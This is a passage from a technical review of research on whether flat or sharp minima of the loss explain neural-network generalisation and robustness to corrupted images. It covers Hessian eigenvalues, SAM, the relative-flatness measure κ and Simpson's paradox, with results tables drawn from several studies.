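| Size of the loss gradient with respect to the image | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 |
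| Sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097–0.196 |
| Accuracy on held-out clean images | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 |

If the gaps in a set ran from 20 to 40 percentage points, choosing by sharpness would on average give a gap 2.9 points above the smallest, compared with 3.6 for clean accuracy and 7.9 for a random choice. Sharpness on clean images clearly helps somewhat to predict performance on corrupted ones. But the intervals for sharpness and clean accuracy overlap heavily, so it isn't clear that sharpness is better than clean accuracy, the simplest method available.

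Nakai and colleagues warn that a small gap does not imply high accuracy. A network with 80% accuracy on training images and 60% on corrupted images has a smaller gap than one with 100% and 75%, but it is less accurate on both. This has little effect on the figures above, because the researchers kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01. Every misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so these networks can misclassify at most about 1.4% of the training images, and the gap is almost the same as the error on corrupted images. However, they did not fix that cut-off in advance, and the correlations were generally weaker when they measured the drop from clean to corrupted test accuracy instead.

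These results conflict less with the negative ones than they first appear to. Nakai and colleagues tested no transformers. They varied settings including the learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay, but not Mixup or RandAugment, the two that broke the relation among ResNets in the earlier study. How well the measures ranked networks also depended on which setting changed. For one of the three architectures, many measures did fairly well when weight decay differed, but about as badly as chance, or worse, when the learning rate differed.

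For transformers, the main objection is that adaptive sharpness corrects only for the scale of individual weights. da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, point out that attention uses certain pairs of weight matrices only through their product, so one can mix the columns of one matrix and undo the mixing in the other without changing the function. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0) have the product 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and so do (3, −2) and (1, 1). If each number can change by a small fraction rho of its size, the product can change by about 2 × rho in the first case and 10 × rho in the second. With a squared loss, the second version is 25 times as sharp by the adaptive measure, although the function is identical.

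da Silva and colleagues calculate that such mixing makes half the weights in a simple attention layer redundant. They define a geodesic sharpness that ignores it, and report stronger correlations with generalisation in large vision and language transformers than any they know of. This is a good reason to distrust the transformer results above, although it doesn't affect the ResNets. Their claim concerns the ordinary gap between training and test performance, so it does not by itself revive the case for shifted data. A strong correlation would also favour flat minima only if it were positive.

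Other recent work on clean test data shows how much the result depends on the training method. In *Communication-Efficient Distributed Training for Collaborative Flat Optima Recovery in Deep Learning* (2025), one sharpness measure had a τ of 0.78 to 0.80 with the generalisation gap when a single machine trained the networks, but only 0.25 to 0.47 when several machines trained them together. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* reports a consistent correlation across convolutional architectures. In its transfer-learning experiments, sharper networks were less accurate, and low learning rates preserved the pretrained network's flatness. Among the CLIP models, by contrast, low learning rates were associated with sharper minima. On corrupted images, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that their flattest networks did worst.

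### Which images the sharpness comes from

Supporters of SharpDRO can answer most of this evidence by pointing out that Huang and colleagues' claim is about sharpness on corrupted images, while Andriushchenko and colleagues measured it on clean training images. These results therefore don't contradict the claim, but they do count against the broader idea that a flat minimum of the ordinary training loss protects a network from whatever shift comes later.

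The reply has a drawback, because measuring sharpness on corrupted images requires labelled corrupted images, and anyone who has those can measure accuracy on them directly. A correlation between sharpness and error would also be hard to interpret, because some correlation is almost guaranteed. As in the earlier logistic regression example, networks that do badly on noisy images tend to have steep slopes on those images, and therefore high worst-case sharpness.

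Andriushchenko and colleagues partly tested the effect of measuring sharpness on altered images by recomputing average adaptive sharpness for the ResNets on training images distorted by RandAugment. At the largest radius, τ between sharpness and test error was −0.74, so the networks that were flatter on distorted images usually did worse. Some of the networks had trained on these distortions and others hadn't, which complicates the comparison, but the result doesn't support the idea that changing the images would produce the expected positive correlation.

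No study appears to have measured weight sharpness on corrupted images across a large pool of networks and compared it with their accuracy on those images. In the closest study, *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness* (2022), Ng, Cho and colleagues changed the inputs instead of the weights. They made ten altered copies of each shifted test example and recorded the share that the network assigned to the class it predicted most often for those copies. If the network classifies eight of ten copies of a photograph as "cat", the score is 0.8 whether or not the photograph shows a cat, so the method needs no labels. Models with higher scores were more accurate on the shifted data, across more than 3,000 image and text models and more than 100 pairs of training and test domains.

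A model's sensitivity to changes in the image also did about as well as sharpness in Nakai and colleagues' comparison. This makes sense because a shift changes the images, not the weights. To show that weight sharpness on corrupted images adds anything, researchers would need to measure curvature separately from slope on one set of corrupted images, then use it to predict accuracy on another set. That prediction would have to beat two simpler ones, one based on the error rate on the first set and the other on the label-free score that Ng and colleagues propose.

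## Whether sharpness causes poor generalisation or accompanies other causes

A trained network's accuracy depends only on the function it has learned, so sharpness can affect accuracy only indirectly, by influencing which function training finds. Rescaling the layers changes plain sharpness without changing the function, so accuracy stays the same. Changes that do alter the function, such as a different learning rate, also alter things other than sharpness, which makes the correlations among the CLIP models hard to interpret.

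Several groups have deliberately varied training and checked whether accuracy changed with sharpness. Most used ordinary test data, and only Mason-Williams and colleagues also tested on corrupted images.

### Lowering the largest eigenvalue

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, varied five aspects of training and measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue on part of the training set. Most of their networks were convolutional VGG-11s trained on CIFAR-10 to 99% training accuracy. To test dropout, they trained a small fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

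| Change in training | Largest eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Learning rate and batch size raised together | Falls | Stays about the same |
| SAM with a larger rho, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| SAM with a larger rho, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Stays the same or drops slightly |
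| Dropout up to 20% | Falls | Rises slightly |
| Dropout at 70% | Falls further | Drops |
| Batch normalisation at a high learning rate | Changes little | Rises |

Kaur and colleagues found that raising the learning rate lowered the largest Hessian eigenvalue, a measure of sharpness, with both small and large batches. Accuracy improved with small batches, as the flatness argument predicts, but not with large ones. At batch sizes in between, the benefit of a high learning rate faded gradually as the batch size grew. Some small-batch networks were much more accurate than large-batch networks with similar eigenvalues.

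The most informative result comes from raising the learning rate and batch size together. Batches of 100 with a learning rate of 0.005 and batches of 500 with a rate of 0.025 have the same ratio of batch size to learning rate, 20,000. Networks with the same ratio had similar accuracy, but those with the higher learning rate had lower eigenvalues. This fits the overshooting argument from the previous section, in which the highest stable curvature is 2 divided by the learning rate, or 400 for the lower rate and 80 for the higher. Accuracy seems to depend on the ratio, which controls how noisy the updates are, while the eigenvalue seems to depend more on the learning rate. In the usual small-batch experiment only the learning rate changes, so accuracy and the eigenvalue change together, and flatness appears to be responsible for the difference in accuracy.

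These results don't rule out a benefit from flatness, because a change in training can lower sharpness but harm generalisation in another way. Dropout at 70% switches off most of the hidden units at each step, and the harm from this could easily outweigh any benefit from flatness. This explanation is less plausible for the joint change in learning rate and batch size, because the benefit and the harm would have to cancel at several batch sizes.

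SAM did not fail with large batches in networks with batch normalisation, where it improved accuracy at both batch sizes. Kaur and colleagues ran each of those settings only once, and they caution that their findings may not hold for other measures of sharpness, such as the trace.

### Small networks whose flattest solutions are known

Nobody knows what the flattest solution looks like in a deep network, so Wen and colleagues (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks, where they could prove which solutions are flattest. Each input was a list of 30 numbers, all +1 or −1, and the label was the product of the first two. They trained the networks on 100 examples with squared loss and measured sharpness as the trace of the Hessian. To find flat solutions, they used SAM with one example per step, which earlier theory had linked to a low trace.

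| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, with a suitable training set | Yes |
| Bias terms | No | No |
| Bias terms and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant that a hidden unit adds to its weighted sum of the inputs. To see why it matters, take a network with biases that fits every training example exactly. The trace is then twice the average, over the examples, of the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. For one example x, that squared length is

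(‖x‖² + 1) × (sum of a² over the active units) + (sum of h² over the active units)

where h is a unit's activation and a is its output weight. The products a × h must add up to the label, +1 or −1. Since p² + q² is never less than 2pq, the squared length is at least 2√(‖x‖² + 1), which is 2√31 or about 11.1. The trace therefore can't be lower than about 22.3.

Two networks reach this minimum. One has a hidden unit for every training example, and each unit switches on only for its own example. No unit switches on for a new input, so the network outputs zero. It is right on 100 of about a billion possible inputs. The other network has four units, one for each combination of signs of the first two input coordinates, and is right on every possible input. Both networks have the same trace, so sharpness doesn't distinguish the one that generalises from the one that doesn't.

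Without biases, the memorising network cannot be built. A unit that switches on for an input x must be off for −x, so apart from ties it is on for exactly half of all inputs. With enough training examples, no unit can switch on for just one of them. Wen and colleagues prove that every flattest solution then generalises, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to the input dimension divided by the number of examples.

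In the network with biases, SAM, which searches for flat minima, found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay did, but it generalised much worse. Its test performance started to decline after 4,000 epochs.

Layer normalisation, which divides the hidden activations by their overall length, reverses this result. Memorising solutions are still among the flattest, yet SAM generalised almost perfectly. It also did so when the researchers capped the size of the first layer so that SAM couldn't lower sharpness just by enlarging the weights. Something other than sharpness must therefore affect which of the equally flat solutions SAM reaches, and it could also explain SAM's gains on ImageNet-C.

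Wen and colleagues did not test shifted data, but their solutions suggest how the networks would respond to it. In the network with batch normalisation, the first-layer weights attached to the two relevant inputs had lengths of about 42.5, while no irrelevant input had more than 5.65, so corrupting the irrelevant inputs should do little damage. The memorising network would fail on its own training examples if a single irrelevant input changed sign. Flatness can therefore accompany either robustness or extreme fragility, depending on something as small as a bias term.

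### Sharpness as a trace of the learned function

Mason-Williams and colleagues (2025) attribute sharpness to the complexity of the learned function, which may come from memorising noise or from a task that needs detailed boundaries between classes.

They use three measures, and higher values mean sharper in all of them:

- **The Fisher–Rao norm** combines the gradient of the loss with the weights.
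- **Relative flatness**, or κ, is the last-layer measure from Zou and colleagues' bound. Despite its name, a high κ means a sharp network.
- **SAM-sharpness** is the average absolute change in loss over 100 very small shifts of the weights.

Their clearest test uses 100 points on two circles, one inside the other, with each circle forming its own class. They varied the inner circle's radius from 0 to 0.9 of the outer one's and trained 100 small networks at each setting. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but both the Fisher–Rao norm and κ rose as the circles moved closer together. Sharpness therefore can't simply be a sign of memorising. Networks that learned random labels on the same kind of data were sharper still, by orders of magnitude when measured by κ.

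Confidence is another possible explanation. Suppose a classifier has one input, one weight w and a boundary at zero, and its training points lie at a distance m on either side. The correct class then leads by a logit difference of wm, and κ is (wm)² × p(1 − p).

| Weight w | Distance m | Logit difference | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.0045 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.0045 |

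Moving the points closer raises κ about 90-fold if the weight stays the same. Longer training could raise the weight to 50, which would return κ to its old value without loosening the boundary. The circle networks all trained for 300 epochs, so those with closer circles may have been sharper because they were less confident.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also fitted networks to functions of two variables. At the same training loss, networks that had learned Rosenbrock's function, a standard test problem with a narrow curved valley, were sharper than those that had learned a simple round bowl. But over the range used, the bowl reaches only 24.5 while Rosenbrock's function reaches about 24,800, and larger outputs can raise sharpness under squared loss without any extra complexity.

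The argument also lacks a measure of complexity that is independent of sharpness, as the researchers acknowledge. In the circle experiment they set the difficulty themselves, but for a network trained on photographs the reasoning risks being circular, because the network's sharpness is part of the evidence that its function is complex.

### Regularised networks that are sharper and more robust

The larger experiments use ten random seeds, with several training runs per seed, with and without regularisation. Each seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The table gives averages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after 100 epochs. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so a network that is 90% confident on a group of images and right on 75% of them has a gap of 0.15 for that group. Training accuracy is the sum of the reported test accuracy and generalisation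 gap.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on corrupted images | Fisher–Rao norm | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 0.186 | 58.6% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.174 | 58.6% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.108 | 66.3% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 0.096 | 67.1% | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 0.077 | 68.8% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
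| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 0.014 | 71.4% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The baseline is the flattest network by both measures and has the worst calibration. Augmentation with SAM raises κ about 140-fold and accuracy on corrupted images by 12.8 points. The augmentation consists of random crops and horizontal flips, so it doesn't directly expose the network to noise or blur.

Other networks and datasets show much the same pattern. TinyImageNet has small images in 200 classes, and the networks for it started from weights trained on ImageNet. Each cell gives the baseline value, then the value with augmentation and SAM.

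| Network and data | Fisher–Rao norm | Accuracy on corrupted images | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.29 → 4.18 | 38.8% → 45.4% | 100% → 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 0.48 → 25.2 | 28.3% → 35.3% | 100% → 68.8% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 → 4.28 | 64.3% → 71.3% | 100% → 98.4% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 0.16 → 5.65 | 40.7% → 41.3% | 100% → 97.6% |
| VGG19, TinyImageNet | 0.34 → 19.2 | 39.1% → 44.4% | 100% → 77.3% |
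| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 → 22.4 | 54.8% → 60.5% | 100% → 65.6% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.65 → 19.7 | 25.9% → 40.3% | 100% → 84.4% |

These results are strong evidence against using sharpness measures to choose between training methods. They don't show that sharpness itself helps, because some networks became sharper without becoming more robust. SAM alone more than tripled the Fisher–Rao norm of VGG19 on CIFAR-100, but accuracy on corrupted images fell from 40.7% to 39.7%. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 256, weight decay raised the norm of VGG19 on CIFAR-10 from 0.004 to 5.12 and lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 71.5% to 68.3%.

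Varying SAM's rho for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 also gave mixed results. At 0.0025, the smallest value, the network was flatter than the baseline and slightly more robust, with 60.1% accuracy on corrupted images. At 0.25 it was far sharper and more robust still, with 68.5% accuracy. At 0.5 its Fisher–Rao norm was even higher, but accuracy fell to 52.8%. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that no level of sharpness is ideal, and describe the causal relationship as unresolved.

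### Simpson's paradox

Mason-Williams and colleagues found the traditional relationship among networks trained without regularisation, with flatter networks having smaller gaps between training and test accuracy. They trained the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with two learning rates and two batch sizes. As the baseline's κ rose from 9 to 35 across the four settings, its gap grew from 15.0 to 28.1 points. With augmentation and SAM, κ ranged from 1,173 to 7,533, but the gap stayed between 6.7 and 6.9 points.

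Simpson's paradox is the name for a relationship that holds within groups and weakens or reverses when the groups are combined. The averages for the same ResNet-18 provide an example:

| Learning rate and batch size | Baseline: Fisher–Rao norm | Baseline: accuracy on corrupted images | Augmentation and SAM: Fisher–Rao norm | Augmentation and SAM: accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
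| 0.01 and 128 | 0.003 | 72.0% | 1.01 | 73.6% |
| 0.01 and 256 | 0.015 | 70.8% | 1.17 | 73.5% |
| 0.001 and 128 | 0.013 | 63.0% | 4.07 | 72.9% |
| 0.001 and 256 | 0.032 | 58.6% | 5.57 | 71.4% |

When both networks are trained with the same method, the flatter one is more accurate in 11 of 12 pairs, including five of the six baseline pairs and all six pairs with augmentation and SAM. When the networks are trained with different methods, the sharper one is more accurate in 15 of 16 pairs. Over all 28 pairs, the sharper network is therefore more accurate in 16, despite the opposite pattern within each method.

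Neither way of grouping the networks isolates the effect of sharpness. The two methods also differ in everything else that augmentation does. Settings within a method differ in learning rate and batch size, which Kaur and colleagues found can change accuracy and sharpness separately. The within-method pattern also didn't hold with weight decay alone, where the sharper settings were more robust, with accuracy on corrupted images rising from 58.6% to 71.0% as κ rose from 60 to 355.

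Mason-Williams and colleagues recommend comparing networks only when their architecture, training settings and starting weights match. This removes some misleading patterns, but the regularisation still changes both sharpness and the learned function.

### Confidence and the choice of measure

The regularised networks may look sharp largely because they fit their training images less closely. The baseline ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached a training loss of about 0.0001, which means it was almost completely confident in the right answers. With augmentation and SAM, the network got about 2.3% of its training images wrong. Each wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.69, so the network's average loss was at least 0.016, or 160 times the baseline's. The vision transformer on CIFAR-10 was much further from a minimum and got about a third of its training images wrong.

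This affects all three measures. The Fisher–Rao norm depends on gradients, which are almost zero on images that the network classifies correctly with near-certainty. SAM-sharpness takes the absolute value of each change in loss, so increases and decreases don't cancel and a slope can dominate. κ falls as confidence grows, as in the one-weight classifier above. None of the tables include a correction such as logit normalisation.

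Better calibration and higher sharpness may therefore both come from reducing the baseline's overconfidence, which improves calibration and raises p(1 − p). The CIFAR-100 result for ResNet-18 is harder to explain this way, because that network still reached 99.5% training accuracy with augmentation and SAM. It would pass the filter of at most 1% training error that Andriushchenko and colleagues used, though its confidence could still differ from the baseline's.

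An experiment with random labels shows how much the choice of sharpness measure can matter. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with increasing shares of random labels, then measured sharpness on the original data. As the share rose from zero to 100%, the Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.03 to 283, but κ rose only from 34 to 47. A network that has memorised wrong labels has steep losses on the correct ones, which can explain the rise in the norm. κ is computed from the last-layer Hessian, which depends on the features and predicted probabilities but not on the labels, so the modest rise in κ is better evidence that a harder function leads to a sharper minimum.

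Supporters of flatness can also object that none of these measures is the worst-case sharpness of the whole network, which SAM aims to reduce. κ covers only the last layer, and SAM-sharpness averages over shifts instead of searching for the worst one. Kaur and colleagues found that SAM lowered the largest eigenvalue at every batch size they tried, and Chen and colleagues found the same on ImageNet. SAM can therefore make a network flatter in its steepest direction while making it sharper by the Fisher–Rao norm or κ. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own results, that SAM makes networks robust in some important directions but not flat overall.

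Different stopping rules may add to the disagreement. Kaur and colleagues stopped training at 99% training accuracy, whereas the baselines in the matched-seed experiments continued training after they had fitted the data. The extra training would have made the baselines' predictions more confident and lowered all three measures.

### Preventing a network from becoming flat

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, defend the link between flatness and generalisation with an experiment that pushes networks away from flat minima. They first study grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and starts to generalise only much later. They trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) for a million steps. κ stayed high while the network was memorising and fell sharply around when it began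 to generalise. Neural collapse, in which the features of each class gather tightly around one point, began earlier, during memorisation.

Because timing alone doesn't establish a cause, they then subtracted a multiple of κ from the training loss, so that training rewarded sharpness:

training loss = cross-entropy − λκ

λ sets the strength of the reward. They applied it to a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

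| Data | Accuracy with sharpness rewarded throughout | Best accuracy | κ just before the reward ended | κ at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | About 60% | About 78% | 2,210 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | About 38% | About 43% | 22,213 | 313 |

When Han and colleagues removed the reward partway through training, validation accuracy rose to the normal level. In a similar experiment, discouraging neural collapse did not change accuracy. They conclude that flatness is probably necessary for good generalisation.

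Rewarding sharpness is the most direct way to intervene on it, but this also changes the network's confidence. Cross-entropy pushes the network towards certainty, and Han and colleagues note that the reward works only when the network is uncertain. The lower accuracy could therefore come from keeping the network uncertain. Han and colleagues also added standard regularisation after removing the reward, which may have helped accuracy recover.

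One of their own theorems shows how closely κ depends on confidence. If neural collapse is complete, κ is at most about

s² × k³ × e^(−sk/(k − 1))

where k is the number of classes and s grows in proportion to the last layer's weights. With ten classes, doubling s from 10 to 20 lowers this limit from about 1.5 to 0.00009. The network becomes more certain of the same answers, and neither its features nor its decision boundaries have to change.

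The claim that flatness is necessary for good generalisation also differs from the claim that flat networks generalise well. The memorising networks of Wen and colleagues are flat but generalise poorly, which is evidence against only the second claim. Mason-Williams and colleagues provide evidence against the first with networks that are sharp and accurate. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 reached 90.8% test accuracy with a κ of 4,971, while the baseline reached 72.0% with a κ of 35. Han and colleagues object that many earlier critics used measures that rescaling can change, but this objection doesn't apply to Mason-Williams and colleagues, who also use κ. The two groups' exact values aren't comparable, since Han and colleagues compute an upper bound on κ and the networks differ.

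Both results make sense if κ rises whenever a network is uncertain, whatever the reason. Augmentation raises κ by making the training images more varied and harder to fit, and it also teaches the network something useful. Rewarding κ directly only keeps the network uncertain.

Han and colleagues also say that encouraging flatter minima does not substantially improve generalisation, although discouraging them harms it. They suggest that ordinary training already finds minima that are flat enough, and that κ may be more useful for diagnosis than as a training target. SharpDRO's gains at high severity don't directly contradict this, because SharpDRO flattens the loss on rare corrupted images, where ordinary training may not have found a flat region.

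Han and colleagues didn't test their networks on shifted data. Repeating their experiment with a logit-normalised κ would keep the network from raising sharpness just by scaling down its logits. Testing the resulting networks on CIFAR-10-C would then show whether preventing flatness reduces accuracy more on corrupted images than on clean ones.
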